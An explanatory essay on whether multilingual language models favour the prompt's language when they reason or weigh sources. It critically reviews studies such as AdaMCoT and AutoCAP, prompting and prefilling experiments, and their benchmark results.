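# Language bias at inference in multilingual language models: the pull toward the prompt's language, and whether fine-tuning removes it

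## What the prompt's language can change in a model's reasoning

A multilingual language model reads and writes text in many languages. Its answers should depend on what the user asks, but they also depend on the prompt language, meaning the language of the user's question. Some of that dependence is proper, since a person who asks in Indonesian usually wants an answer in Indonesian. Language bias at inference, meaning when a trained model is being used, is a tendency to reason in one language rather than another, or to follow a source in one language over a source in another, when the content alone gives no reason to. The bias is a pull toward the prompt's language when the model favors the language the user wrote in.

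In one example from *AdaMCoT*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, a question in Indonesian: *Jalan tol mana di Singapura yang terpanjang?* ("Which expressway in Singapore is the longest?"). The model named the Kallang–Paya Lebar Expressway, which is 12 kilometres long. They then trained the model further so that it could reason in a different language before answering. The retrained model reasoned in English and correctly named, in Indonesian, the Pan Island Expressway, though it gave the length as about 44 kilometres instead of 42.8.

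Zheng and colleagues credit the model's "richer English-based knowledge". This is plausible, but they do not show what the original model answers when asked in English. That one query would have shown whether the original model already had the fact but failed to retrieve it when asked in Indonesian, or whether the extra training helped in some other way.

### How a model gets from a question to an answer

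A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the model gives *all* a probability of 0.44 and *the* 0.33 after "So long and thanks for". The system picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set by training.

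A language model predicts each token from the text so far, so it needs no separate mechanism to favor the prompt's language. If the text is Indonesian, Indonesian tokens tend to be likely continuations, because Indonesian sentences in the training data are mostly followed by more Indonesian. Zheng and colleagues give roughly this explanation of the pull toward the prompt's language. The model's own output has the same effect. Once the model has written a sentence in English, that sentence is part of the text from which it predicts the next token, and more English becomes likely.

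A technique called prefilling exploits this by supplying the first words of the model's reasoning. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) began a model's reasoning with the phrase "Here's a thinking process to solve the problem:", translated into the user's language, and let the model continue.

Reasoning here means a chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. In a word problem from Jurafsky and Martin, a man feeds the birds half a cup of seed every morning and every afternoon from December through February. The chain adds 31, 31 and 28 days to get 90, adds two half cups to get one cup a day, and ends with 90 cups. Writing the steps down helps because the model can use them when it generates later tokens. The reasoning language is the language of these steps, and it can differ from the prompt language and the answer language.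 In the corrected Singapore example, the prompt and the answer were in Indonesian, but the reasoning language, according to Zheng and colleagues, was English.

### What training fixes and what a prompt can change

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token over an enormous body of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Most of the model's information about the world comes from this stage. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that, when asked to translate "The small dog" into French, responded with "The small dog crossed the road."

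Fine-tuning is any further training of a pretrained model's weights. It can use imitation, where the model learns to reproduce example responses, or reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own responses and training makes the high-reward ones more probable. An instruction-tuned model has learned to follow instructions, mainly from examples of instructions with good responses. It may write out some steps, particularly if the prompt asks for them, but it hasn't been trained to write long chains of thought. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought by default, usually by applying reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

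A reward that depends only on the final number is the same whether the model writes its steps in Indonesian or in English. Developers who care which language the model uses have to reward that separately, which is possible because a program can check the language of an output.

Llama 3.1 8B, an instruction-tuned model, gave its wrong answer about the KPE in a single sentence with no steps, so there was no reasoning language to observe. A reasoning model often writes out pages of steps, and the language of those steps can be observed.

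Both stages of training have a training mix, the share of each language in the data. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), a study of what models know about different countries, puts the multilingual part of Llama 3's training data at 8%, up from about 2% for Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own account, lists eight supported languages. Indonesian is not among them, although the underlying model trained on a broader collection of languages. The mix in later training can be even narrower. Mofakhami and colleagues point out that most open datasets of reasoning examples are in English only. A model may therefore have trained on a lot of Indonesian text but never on a long piece of reasoning in Indonesian.

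Prompting is a form of run-time control, which means changing a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A prompt changes the text from which the model predicts, and its effect ends with the conversation. Besides instructions and prefilling, run-time control includes voting among answers that the model reached in several languages and directly editing its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. The effects of these methods are also temporary. Some goals can be reached through either run-time control or fine-tuning. For example, language routing, which means choosing a reasoning language for each question, can come from a prompt that asks the model to choose or from fine-tuning that teaches it to, as in *AdaMCoT*.

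### Reasoning language, weight and accuracy

The term "language bias" is used for three different properties of a model: which language it reasons in, how much weight it gives to material in each language, and how accurate it is in each. Researchers measure these properties in different ways, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

For the reasoning language the tool is language identification. A small classifier reads the chain of thought and reports what language it is in. Mofakhami and colleagues count the percentage of chains that are mostly in the prompt language. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, told models which language to use and computed language consistency, the share of outputs that comply. For N outputs it is

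(1/N) × Σ 1[rᵢ = ℓᵢ]

where ℓᵢ is the requested language for output i, rᵢ is the language the classifier detects in the reasoning, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. They compute the same quantity separately for the final answer, and with good reason. On the hardest problems in their test, the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking fell below 90% consistency in its reasoning for five of eight languages, and in its answers for none. A user who read only the answers would have noticed nothing. The measure is a blunt one all the same. A chain that sets up the problem in Indonesian and does the algebra in English still gets a single label.

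Weight is harder to isolate, because two sources in different languages usually differ in other ways too. The remedy is to make them equal and then swap their languages. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, planted two contradictory sentences in a collection of news articles up to about 25,000 words long. One sentence names John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of Cinderfax, an invented band, and the other names John Ashwren. In the first version of the collection the Delcroft sentence and its article are in English and the Ashwren ones in Chinese; in the second version the languages change places. The model then has to name the vocalist, once for each version:

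- If it answers Ashwren and then Delcroft, it has followed the Chinese text both times.
- If it answers Delcroft and then Ashwren, it has followed the English text both times.
- If it gives the same name twice, something other than language decided, perhaps the form of the name.
- If it gives neither name in one or both versions, retrieval has failed.

Östling and Kurfalı exclude the last two outcomes and test whether the first two occur equally often. An uneven score therefore describes only the pairs where language determined the outcome, which may be a small part of the total. It also shows only a preference for a particular language, such as Chinese, not a pull toward the prompt's language. To detect that pull, they had to repeat every question in five prompt languages.

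A second design measures the pull directly by keeping the documents fixed and changing the language of the question. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, for instance one in Korean and one in English. They had altered the English article so that the two disagreed about a fact, and they asked about that fact in Korean and then in English. Their measure is the percentage of answers that match the Korean article when the question is in Korean, minus the percentage that match it when the question is in English. This difference would be about zero if the question's language had no effect. To keep the models from answering from memory, Ki and colleagues used only facts more recent than each model's training data, and only questions that the model got wrong without the articles.

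*Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) compares how accurately models cite the right document when it is in English and when it is in another language.

Accuracy seems the simplest of the three to measure, since researchers can ask the same questions in several languages and count the right answers. On Cross-MMLU, a set of 150 multiple-choice questions in parallel versions, Zheng and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.0% in English, 68.0% in Chinese and 67.3% in Indonesian. These scores correspond to 123, 102 and 101 correct answers, so the English lead is substantial, but Chinese and Indonesian differ by only one question.

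Translation can distort such comparisons. Meta used Google Translate to produce its own multilingual version of MMLU, the large exam-style test from which Cross-MMLU derives, and a clumsy translation can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Parallel questions also don't control which language the model reasons in, so a good score "in Indonesian" may come from a model that reasoned entirely in English.

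The table below uses invented models and numbers to show how much the three measures can differ. All three models receive questions in Indonesian, except in the column for English accuracy. In the swap test, 50% means no preference.

| Invented model | Reasons in Indonesian | Follows the Indonesian text, in swapped pairs that language decided | Accuracy, asked in English | Accuracy, asked in Indonesian |
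|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 97% | 51% | 80% | 60% |
| Q | 3% | 52% | 80% | 78% |
| R | 4% | 90% | 80% | 79% |

Model P reasons in the user's language and treats sources evenly, but it gets 20 more questions wrong in every hundred when the user writes in Indonesian. Model Q almost never reasons in the user's language, and its accuracy hardly drops. Model R behaves like Q except when it is given two documents that disagree, where it favors the Indonesian one. Steering P into reasoning in English might well improve its accuracy. The same remedy would not change R's preference for Indonesian sources, because R already reasons in English.

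Language consistency and accuracy can also move in opposite directions in real models. Shafique and Marchisio gave mathematics problems in Bengali to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model. Between the easiest level and the next, the share of its reasoning in Bengali fell from 97.9% to 1.6%, while its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9% even though the problems were harder. Judged only by consistency, the model would have seemed to break down, and its accuracy would not have revealed the change of language. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model solved more problems by switching to a language that is dominant inside it. This is an interpretation, because they did not compare results on the same problems with and without the switch.

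In Östling and Kurfalı's news experiment, most of the 12 models tended to pass over the Russian text when sources conflicted. Östling and Kurfalı found no corresponding failure to retrieve the facts when the whole collection was in Russian, so poor reading of Russian cannot fully explain why the models passed it over.

### Three views of the pull

Zheng and colleagues hold that the pull toward the prompt's language is hard to overcome by prompting alone, but that fine-tuning can overcome it. Others think run-time control is enough. Still others think the stronger pull is toward English, or whichever language dominates a model's training, whatever language the user writes in, an idea reflected in the title of *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025). These views differ on four questions: whether models really favour text in the prompt's language, whether uneven training data explains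 any such preference, what fine-tuning changes, and when the pull is a fault.

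## The view that only fine-tuning overcomes the pull

Zheng and colleagues hold that, without fine-tuning, a model reasons in the prompt's language by default and gives that language too much weight when it combines answers reached in several languages. They offer an observation of their own only for the second claim, from their trial of AutoCAP, a rival method that works entirely through prompts.

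### How AutoCAP puts languages to a vote

A model that solves the same problem in several languages will sometimes reach different answers, and a vote can settle which one to give. Earlier voting methods needed a person to choose the languages and counted every language equally. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AutoCAP*, handed both decisions to the model:

1. A prompt gives the model the question, the language it is in, and a list of languages with the family, branch and share of pretraining data of each. The model picks several of them, six in the main experiments.
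2. A follow-up prompt tells the model to give each chosen language a weight.
3. The model works through the problem once in each language.
4. A weighted vote picks the final answer.

If aᵢ is the answer reached in language i and wᵢ is the weight of that language, the winning answer is

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[aᵢ = a]

The bracket again equals 1 for a match, so the sum is the total weight for answer a, and argmax picks the answer with the largest total.

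In an invented example using the expressway question, the prompt is in Indonesian. Reasoning in Indonesian gives the wrong answer, the Kallang–Paya Lebar Expressway, with a weight of 0.9. Reasoning in English and in Chinese gives the right answer, the Pan Island Expressway, with weights of 0.5 and 0.3. The wrong answer wins by 0.9 to 0.8, but with equal weights it would have lost by two votes to one. A high enough weight on the prompt's language can therefore cancel the benefit of consulting other languages.

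The weights helped somewhat in the original experiments. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, in ten languages other than English. AutoCAP averaged 78.6%, against 75.5% for an equal vote among languages chosen by hand. The average fell to 76.4% when they set every weight to 1, and to 72.0% when they kept the weights but chose the languages at random, so the choice of languages mattered about three times as much as the weights. In one worked example, the model answered correctly in three languages and incorrectly in three others, and weighting the votes produced the correct result.

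### The voting-weight observation

Zheng and colleagues ran AutoCAP on two open instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In an appendix, they write that the model "consistently assigns higher weights" to languages that match the prompt. They conclude that, without fine-tuning, prompt engineering "struggles to overcome" the bias. Their evidence would not support the stronger claim that it cannot, since they publish no weights, question count or breakdown by language, and do not say which of the two models they mean. The April 2026 revision repeats the passage without adding figures.

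The pull may come from how their prompts are worded. Under the weighting prompt, the model scores each language from 0 to 1 according to its "relevance to the query". If the query is in Indonesian, it is reasonable to score Indonesian high. The model may be describing the question rather than predicting which language will produce the best reasoning.

The templates also have the model set the weights before it has reasoned in any language, so a weight can't reflect the quality of its chain of thought in Indonesian or English. At best, the weight is a forecast of how well the model will do in each language. Models may be poor at such forecasts for reasons unrelated to a pull toward the prompt's language.

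Other parts of the prompts push the opposite way. The selection prompt for Llama puts English at 65% of the training data and three groups of other languages at 25% between them. That overstates the other languages' share if only 8% of Llama 3's data was really multilingual. Indonesian isn't on the list. The weighting prompt also includes a sample reply in which English gets 0.8 and Chinese gets 0.2. If Llama still gave Indonesian the highest weight, the case for a real pull would be stronger than Zheng and colleagues make it, but we can't tell whether it did without the numbers.

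A better test would keep the language being weighted fixed and change only the language of the question:

Δ = w(Indonesian | question in Indonesian) − w(Indonesian | same question in English)

A positive average Δ would show that the prompt's language affects the weight. Comparing the weights with how often each reasoning language leads to the right answer would show whether the extra weight is a mistake. AutoCAP's main benchmark has parallel questions in 32 languages, so the records of its runs may already contain most of the data needed.

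Even a real preference might change few results. My invented case had three languages, but AutoCAP used six. Suppose the prompt's language has a weight of 0.9 and the other five have 0.5 each. If two of the five agree on a different answer, they outvote the prompt's language by 1.0 to 0.9. A moderate preference therefore decides the vote only when the other languages disagree with each other.

The original experiments also contain a counterexample of sorts, at the stage where the model selects languages. Zhang and colleagues chart the ten reasoning languages that GPT-3.5 picked. Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai are not among them, although the model received questions in all four. The list it chose from may not have included these languages, but a prompt was still enough to make GPT-3.5 plan its reasoning in languages other than the user's.

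Choosing a language for the reasoning does not ensure that the model reasons in it. Zheng and colleagues prompted the model to "reason step-by-step to solve the following question in" the chosen language, then gave the question in its original language. This instruction is ambiguous, since "in English" could describe the question or the reasoning. They do not report which language the model then used, though they could have checked with a language classifier. If Llama reverted to Indonesian in all six attempts, the vote was among six Indonesian chains of thought. That would be good evidence for their other claim, that untuned models reason in the prompt's language by default.

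The evidence is stronger that models choose badly when a prompt lets them pick the strategy. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *No One Fits All*, compared prompting strategies in ten languages on four benchmarks. Letting the model choose its own strategy did worse than translating the question. Their remedy was a small, separate classifier that picks the strategy without changing the language model's weights. If a model chooses poorly, that is a reason to take the choice away from it, and fine-tuning is only one way to do that.

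### How AdaMCoT trains a model to choose

AdaMCoT, short for Adaptive Multilingual Chain-of-Thought, replaces AutoCAP's vote with a single choice that the model learns in training. The pool of training prompts contains about 1 million in English and 1.1 million in Chinese from existing collections, plus prompts in English, Chinese and Indonesian that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, generated. Zheng and colleagues turn a prompt into a training example as follows:

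1. They rephrase the prompt in English, Chinese and Indonesian, and the base model responds to each version. These responses are the candidate pieces of intermediate reasoning.
2. GPT-4o turns each candidate into a final answer in the prompt's language, keeping the candidate's meaning.
3. The base model also answers the original prompt directly, with no detour through another language.
4. GPT-4o scores every final answer from 0 to 10, taking account of factual accuracy, invented content, repetition and whether the answer follows the instruction.
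5. They keep the highest-scoring answer, provided it scores at least 9, along with the reasoning that led to it.

In the illustration, the prompt is a Malay question about China's representative animal. The candidate answers include a white ape, a crested ibis, a tiger and the panda, and only those that score 9 or more are kept.

A finished example is one continuous text containing the prompt, a phrase that opens the reasoning, the reasoning, a phrase that opens the final answer, and the answer in the prompt's language. Examples of direct answers leave out the reasoning. The opening phrase does the routing. In a printed output from the tuned Llama, it reads "The answer should be thinking in English", and a direct answer from the tuned Qwen begins with a similar phrase about answering directly. The word the model predicts after "thinking in" sets its reasoning language. The phrase has the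 same effect as prefilling, except that the model generates it.

Zheng and colleagues call this reward-based fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate examples selected using GPT-4o's scores, which isn't reinforcement learning in the usual sense. They also write that they set the attention on the prompt to zero during training. They presumably mean that they ignore errors in predicting the prompt's own words, since zero attention would hide the question from the model.

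The training used LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns a small correction:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

B is a tall matrix with r columns and A is a wide one with r rows. Zheng and colleagues set r to 32 and α to 64, which doubles the product BA. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, B and A together hold about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W. This training does not teach the model a language from scratch. One pass through the data took 7 to 7.5 hours per model on eight H100 processors.

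AdaMCoT also takes less computation to run than AutoCAP. Based on the templates, AutoCAP needs one call to select languages, one to set weights and six to reason. AdaMCoT needs only one call, though it is longer than a direct answer. Later voting methods have tried to reduce computation in other ways. *Less Languages, Less Tokens* (2026), for example, drops some lines of reasoning before they finish.

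### Results in 32 languages

The main benchmark is a multilingual version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which popular misconceptions make wrong answers tempting. Zheng and colleagues used a multiple-choice format and compared AdaMCoT with the base models, AutoCAP and QAlign. QAlign is also a fine-tuning method, which trains a model to translate questions and then to follow instructions in English. The averages below are unweighted means of the published scores for all 32 languages.

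| TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | Llama, average | Llama, English | Llama, Indonesian | Qwen, average | Qwen, English | Qwen, Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.2 | 57.2 | 46.9 | 45.1 | 60.6 | 59.1 |
| AutoCAP | 47.0 | 49.2 | 50.5 | 39.4 | 53.5 | 50.1 |
| QAlign | 40.5 | 38.3 | 42.2 | 38.8 | 59.5 | 52.3 |
| AdaMCoT | 54.9 | 59.2 | 59.6 | 50.0 | 62.6 | 52.4 |

AdaMCoT improved Llama by 6.7 percentage points on average and Qwen by 4.9. Llama improved in 31 languages and got worse only in Tamil. Zheng and colleagues describe gains of 2.1% in English, 9.0% in Chinese and 12.7% in Indonesian as relative, but these are percentage points. The relative gains are larger, at 3.6%, 18.0% and 27.1%.

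Qwen's results are more mixed. After fine-tuning, its scores on this benchmark rose in 26 languages and fell in Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, Indonesian, Swedish and Vietnamese. Zheng and colleagues mention only the small fall in Chinese. The score in Indonesian fell by 6.7 points, even though Indonesian was one of the three languages they had specifically trained the model to reason in.

Some of the largest gains are hard to explain by better access to English knowledge. The tuned Llama scored 71.5% in Portuguese and 68.0% in Hungarian, compared with 59.2% in English. The tuned Qwen scored 76.9% and 70.0%, compared with 62.6% in English. A model relying on its English knowledge should score roughly no higher in other languages than in English. Something about the Portuguese and Hungarian versions of the test, perhaps the answer options, probably contributes to the higher scores. The overall result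 still holds without those two languages, with average gains of 6.0 points for Llama and 4.0 for Qwen.

The comparison with AutoCAP mostly matches Zheng and colleagues' account. AutoCAP beat the untuned Llama in only 9 of 32 languages and the untuned Qwen in 2. It beat AdaMCoT on Llama in Armenian, Kannada and Tamil. But the Armenian and Kannada scores look strange. AutoCAP reportedly lifted Llama from 32.0% to 54.8% in Armenian and reached 58.9% in Kannada, far above its own 49.2% in English. Misordered columns would explain these scores at least as well as a real effect.

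AutoCAP's poor scores are weak evidence of a pull toward the prompt's language. For English questions, such a pull would put extra weight on the language these models generally handle best, yet AutoCAP lowered Llama's score by 8.0 points and Qwen's by 7.1. In Indonesian, where the pull should have lowered scores, AutoCAP raised Llama's by 3.6 points. Zheng and colleagues also blame AutoCAP's haphazard choice of languages and the model's weak reasoning in many of them, which explains the English losses much better.

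QAlign did even worse on average, so fine-tuning does not in itself solve the problem. The comparison is somewhat unfair to QAlign because Zheng and colleagues trained its translation stage on mathematics problems, as in the original work, and then tested it on popular misconceptions. They did replace the mathematical instructions in its later stage with general ones. Still, the result shows that the kind of fine-tuning matters a great deal.

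Fine-tuning also made some correct answers wrong, which the averages don't show. Across the 32 languages, Zheng and colleagues count 3,637 Llama answers that went from wrong to right and 1,960 that went from right to wrong, or more than one new error for every two corrections. The balance was better in Indonesian, with 144 corrections and 45 new errors.

On two smaller tests, the tuning did not narrow Llama's gap between English and Indonesian. On Cross-MMLU, its scores in both languages rose by 2.0 points, which left the gap at 14.7 points. On Cross-LogiQA, a set of 176 logic questions, the gap stayed at 14.8 points. Chinese did catch up a little on both tests. The Indonesian results count against the idea that Llama does badly in Indonesian because it reasons in Indonesian, since the tuned Llama tended to reason in English on these tests and the deficit remained. Zheng and colleagues suggest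 that the models still have trouble understanding prompts in languages they saw little of in training, a problem that reasoning in English would do little to fix.

The tuned models gave the same answer across languages much more often. On Cross-LogiQA, Qwen's cross-lingual consistency, which counts matching answers whether right or wrong, rose from 59.1% to 85.8%. Much of that agreement was on wrong answers. The tuned Qwen got 62.5% of the Indonesian questions right, so it was right in all three languages on at most 62.5% of the questions. If the measure counts only questions with the same answer in all three languages, Qwen gave the same wrong answer in all three on at least 23% of them.

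### Whether AdaMCoT removed the pull

The bias showed up in voting weights, but the evidence that fine-tuning removes it is a rise in accuracy. Zheng and colleagues did not give the tuned models the weighting task, so nobody knows whether those models still favor the prompt's language when they set weights. A tuned Llama could reason in English by default and still give Indonesian a weight of 0.9 when the prompt is in Indonesian.

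The evidence on reasoning language is more direct, and it differs between the two models. Among the TruthfulQA answers that changed between right and wrong, the tuned Llama had most often reasoned in English, and direct answers were the next most common. It occasionally reasoned in languages outside its three training languages, such as Marathi, Serbian and Nepali. So training clearly can move Llama away from the prompt's language, but the evidence covers only the answers that changed, because the chart leaves out questions that the model got right both before and after training or wrong both times.

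The tuned Qwen mostly answers directly, in the prompt's language, with English and Chinese reasoning close behind, yet its accuracy rose. Zheng and colleagues argue that Qwen's internal representations are already largely shared between languages, so it can draw on knowledge from other languages without writing in them. They may be right, but then Qwen's gains do not come from overcoming a pull toward the prompt's language, which its visible output still follows most of the time.

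Zheng and colleagues also used UMAP to project each model's internal representations onto a map, then measured how far the clusters for other languages lay from the English one. After tuning, the average distance fell from 9.87 to 9.39 for Llama and from 11.19 to 10.05 for Qwen. UMAP preserves which points are neighbors better than it preserves distances, so a change of 5% or 10% is hard to interpret. Even a reliable change in distance would not show whether a model prefers one language to another.

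A rival explanation for the gains is distillation, in which a weaker model improves by learning from a stronger one's output. The tuned models may simply have learned to answer more like GPT-4o. Zheng and colleagues describe a method in which GPT-4o wrote the final answer in every training example that went through another language, and they used GPT-4o's scores to choose which examples to keep. This conflicts with their statement that the base model generated all the training data.

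One experiment partly addresses this. It uses Llama and CrossAlpaca-Eval 2.0, a set of open-ended questions on which GPT-4o grades each response from 0 to 10. Zheng and colleagues compared the full method with versions that always answer directly or always reason in the same language:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | English | Chinese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.33 | 7.53 | 7.51 |
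| Always direct | 8.35 | 7.38 | 7.59 |
| Always reasons in English | 8.35 | 7.71 | 7.86 |
| Always reasons in Chinese | 6.99 | 7.38 | 7.23 |
| Always reasons in Indonesian | 7.11 | 7.21 | 7.59 |
| Chooses, trained without the cut at 9 | 8.23 | 8.07 | 8.11 |
| Chooses, full method | 8.35 | 8.13 | 8.13 |

Nearly all of the benefit from tuning depends on the step through another language. The version that always answers directly barely differs from the base model, and in Chinese it is slightly worse. If the tuning had only given Llama better facts or a style that GPT-4o rates highly, that version should have shown some of the benefit too.

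The strength of this evidence depends on how Zheng and colleagues got the model to answer directly, which they don't report. If they took one fully tuned model and forced it to answer directly, the result counts heavily against distillation, because that model had trained on GPT-4o's writing and gained nothing from it. If they trained a separate model on direct answers alone, it never saw any text by GPT-4o, only answers that GPT-4o had selected, so the result would be weak evidence of what the other versions learned from GPT-4o's writing.

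The same experiment supports choosing a language for each question. The full method beat constant English reasoning by 0.42 points in Chinese and 0.27 in Indonesian. These are relative gains of 5.4% and 3.4%, although Zheng and colleagues report 5.2% and 9.3%. A model that chooses can beat every fixed language if different questions suit different languages and it can tell which language suits each question. The cut at 9 contributed little outside English.

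GPT-4o selected the training examples and also graded the test on similar criteria, so the model was tuned toward the kind of answers its grader favored. To check the grading, Zheng and colleagues showed 50 of GPT-4o's gradings to three language experts and found 86% agreement. This suggests that gross errors were uncommon, but it can't rule out a bias of 0.3 points out of 10 in favor of the tuned model. The multiple-choice tests avoid this problem because they have fixed correct answers.

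The individual cases are suggestive at best. When asked in Chinese for the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses, the base Llama answers 1/4, while the tuned model works in English and correctly answers 3/4. Another Chinese prompt asks for the last two lines of a pantun, a traditional Malay and Indonesian verse form. The tuned model reasons in Indonesian, which is neither the prompt's language nor the dominant training language, so this is a good example of real routing. Zheng and colleagues' claim that its lines follow the form better than the base model's is doubtful. A pantun normally rhymes *abab*, which neither version does, and its second half should move from the opening image to the poem's point. The base model's closing lines, about a grandmother's stories and the beauty of the world, arguably do this better than the tuned model's, which stay with the flowers and birds of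 the opening.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They trained with only three reasoning languages, and adding more would complicate training. Rewriting into the prompt's language can distort the meaning, and good training prompts are scarce for many languages. They don't discuss comparing their tuned model with the untuned one told to reason in English and answer in Indonesian, which would test their main conclusion most directly. AutoCAP is a poor substitute for this comparison because it adds the model's choice of six languages, its guesses at their weights and a vote.

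Zhang and colleagues reprint earlier results suggesting that simply telling a model to reason in English can help a great deal. On the MGSM problems, GPT-3.5 averaged 51.0% when told to reason in the language of the question and 57.8% when told to reason in English. In Bengali, its score rose from 26.4% to 50.0%, without fine-tuning for the purpose.

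## The view that prompts and other run-time controls are enough

GPT-3.5's jump in Bengali when only the instruction changed supports the view that run-time controls are enough. The weights were the same both times, so the model could already solve the extra problems but failed to when it reasoned in Bengali. If that is typical, the ability to reason in a better language is already in the weights, and developers only need a way to reach it at run time. AutoCAP's poor results are a weak objection, because one voting method's failure doesn't show that a simpler prompt would fail, let alone prefilling or editing the model's activations.

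The shallowest run-time methods change the wording of the question, others steer the model's reasoning, and the deepest change the values computed inside the network.

### Restating or translating the question

The early methods were prompt templates. In 2023, Huang, Tang and colleagues introduced cross-lingual-thought prompting (XLT), which uses a single template for all languages. The model restates the question in English and then solves it step by step. The same year, Qin, Chen and colleagues introduced cross-lingual prompting, which uses one prompt to have the model work out the question's meaning in another language and a second to have it solve the problem. Both methods improved the accuracy of the models of the time in languages other than English.

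A model that misreads a question will also mistranslate it when restating it in English. Comparing the model's own translations with better ones shows how much this matters. In *Bridging the Language Gaps in Large Language Models with Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Intervention*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models each question in its original language, in English translated by Google Translate, and in the model's own English translation. The self-translation prompt contained only the name of the language, the question, and the cue "English:". The main model was BLOOMZ-7B1-MT, an open multilingual model with 7 billion parameters. For mathematics, they used a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned for the subject.

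| Accuracy (%), average over languages | Original question | Model translates first | Google translates first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects (XCOPA) | 61.6 | 59.8 | 73.3 |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | 75.0 | 79.4 | 76.6 |
| Pronouns (XWinograd) | 57.1 | 43.0 | 57.6 |
| Common sense (XCSQA) | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.5 |
| Logical relations (XNLI) | 46.5 | 43.6 | 50.7 |
| Facts (MZsRE) | 40.0 | 33.2 | 73.6 |
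| School mathematics (MGSM) | 39.4 | 21.4 | 46.7 |

Google's translations improved BLOOMZ's results on all seven tests, while the model's own translations worsened them on six. The difference was clearest on the factual questions. BLOOMZ could answer nearly three-quarters of them from a good English translation, so it had most of the facts, but it could not retrieve them when given the original question or its own translation.

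This supports only half of the rival view, because the knowledge was in the weights but a translation system outside the model made it available. BLOOMZ translates poorly by current standards, so a newer model would probably lose less by doing its own translation.

### Instructions and prefilled reasoning

A developer can also leave the question unchanged and tell the model which language to think in. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a plain instruction and prefilling on six open reasoning models. Four were distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models trained to imitate its output, and two were Skywork-OR1 models. The 370 questions, each presented in 11 languages, came from AIME, an American mathematics competition; GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; and MGSM.

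The plain instruction was "Please always think in English", with English replaced by the target language and the sentence written in that language. For prefilling, Qi and colleagues began the reasoning with "By request, I will start thinking in" followed by the language, also translated. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the plain instruction and the second is for prefilling.

| Model | AIME: requested language used (%) | AIME: accuracy (%) | GPQA: requested language used (%) | GPQA: accuracy (%) | MGSM: requested language used (%) | MGSM: accuracy (%) |
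|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, 1.5B | 49.0 → 86.6 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 33.1 → 80.2 | 10.5 → 6.9 | 54.0 → 86.1 | 28.6 → 21.8 |
| Distilled R1, 7B | 48.5 → 90.7 | 17.4 → 8.3 | 44.4 → 88.1 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 79.3 → 93.9 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| Distilled R1, 14B | 40.9 → 95.9 | 27.2 → 14.4 | 42.8 → 96.6 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 83.2 → 97.0 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
| Distilled R1, 32B | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 | 42.3 → 96.6 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 94.0 → 98.8 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
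| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 27.6 → 84.1 | 31.2 → 17.2 | 23.7 → 81.1 | 26.6 → 23.4 | 72.8 → 92.1 | 57.3 → 51.7 |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 | 32.8 → 94.7 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 83.1 → 98.6 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

Under the plain instruction, the 32B distilled model used the requested language 46.3% of the time on AIME and 42.3% on GPQA. One prefilled sentence raised both figures above 96%. So the model could already reason in those languages, and getting it to do so did not require more training.

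The 46.3% seems lower than what a typical user would see, because it averages all 121 pairings of question language and requested language, including a Thai question with a request to think in German. When the two languages matched, the 32B model complied about two-thirds of the time. Compliance also varied strangely between languages. On AIME questions in Russian, Bengali and Telugu, the model thought in the requested language more than 96% of the time. When asked to think in French on French questions, it thought in English 97% of the time, and on Japanese questions it mostly thought in Chinese. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, also had trouble thinking in French on request.

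Prefilling lowered accuracy in nearly every case. Qi and colleagues write that the loss shrinks as models get larger, but on AIME this is only roughly true, and only when the loss is measured as a share of correct answers. The four distilled models, from smallest to largest, lost 44%, 52%, 47% and 33% of their correct answers.

The loss may come from the language the model reasons in rather than from prefilling itself. When a model is told to think in Thai but thinks in English, its score under the plain instruction benefits from its English reasoning. Prefilling removes that benefit. Qi and colleagues found that English reasoning remained the most accurate after prefilling, even for questions in other languages, which suggests that most of the loss comes from the language.

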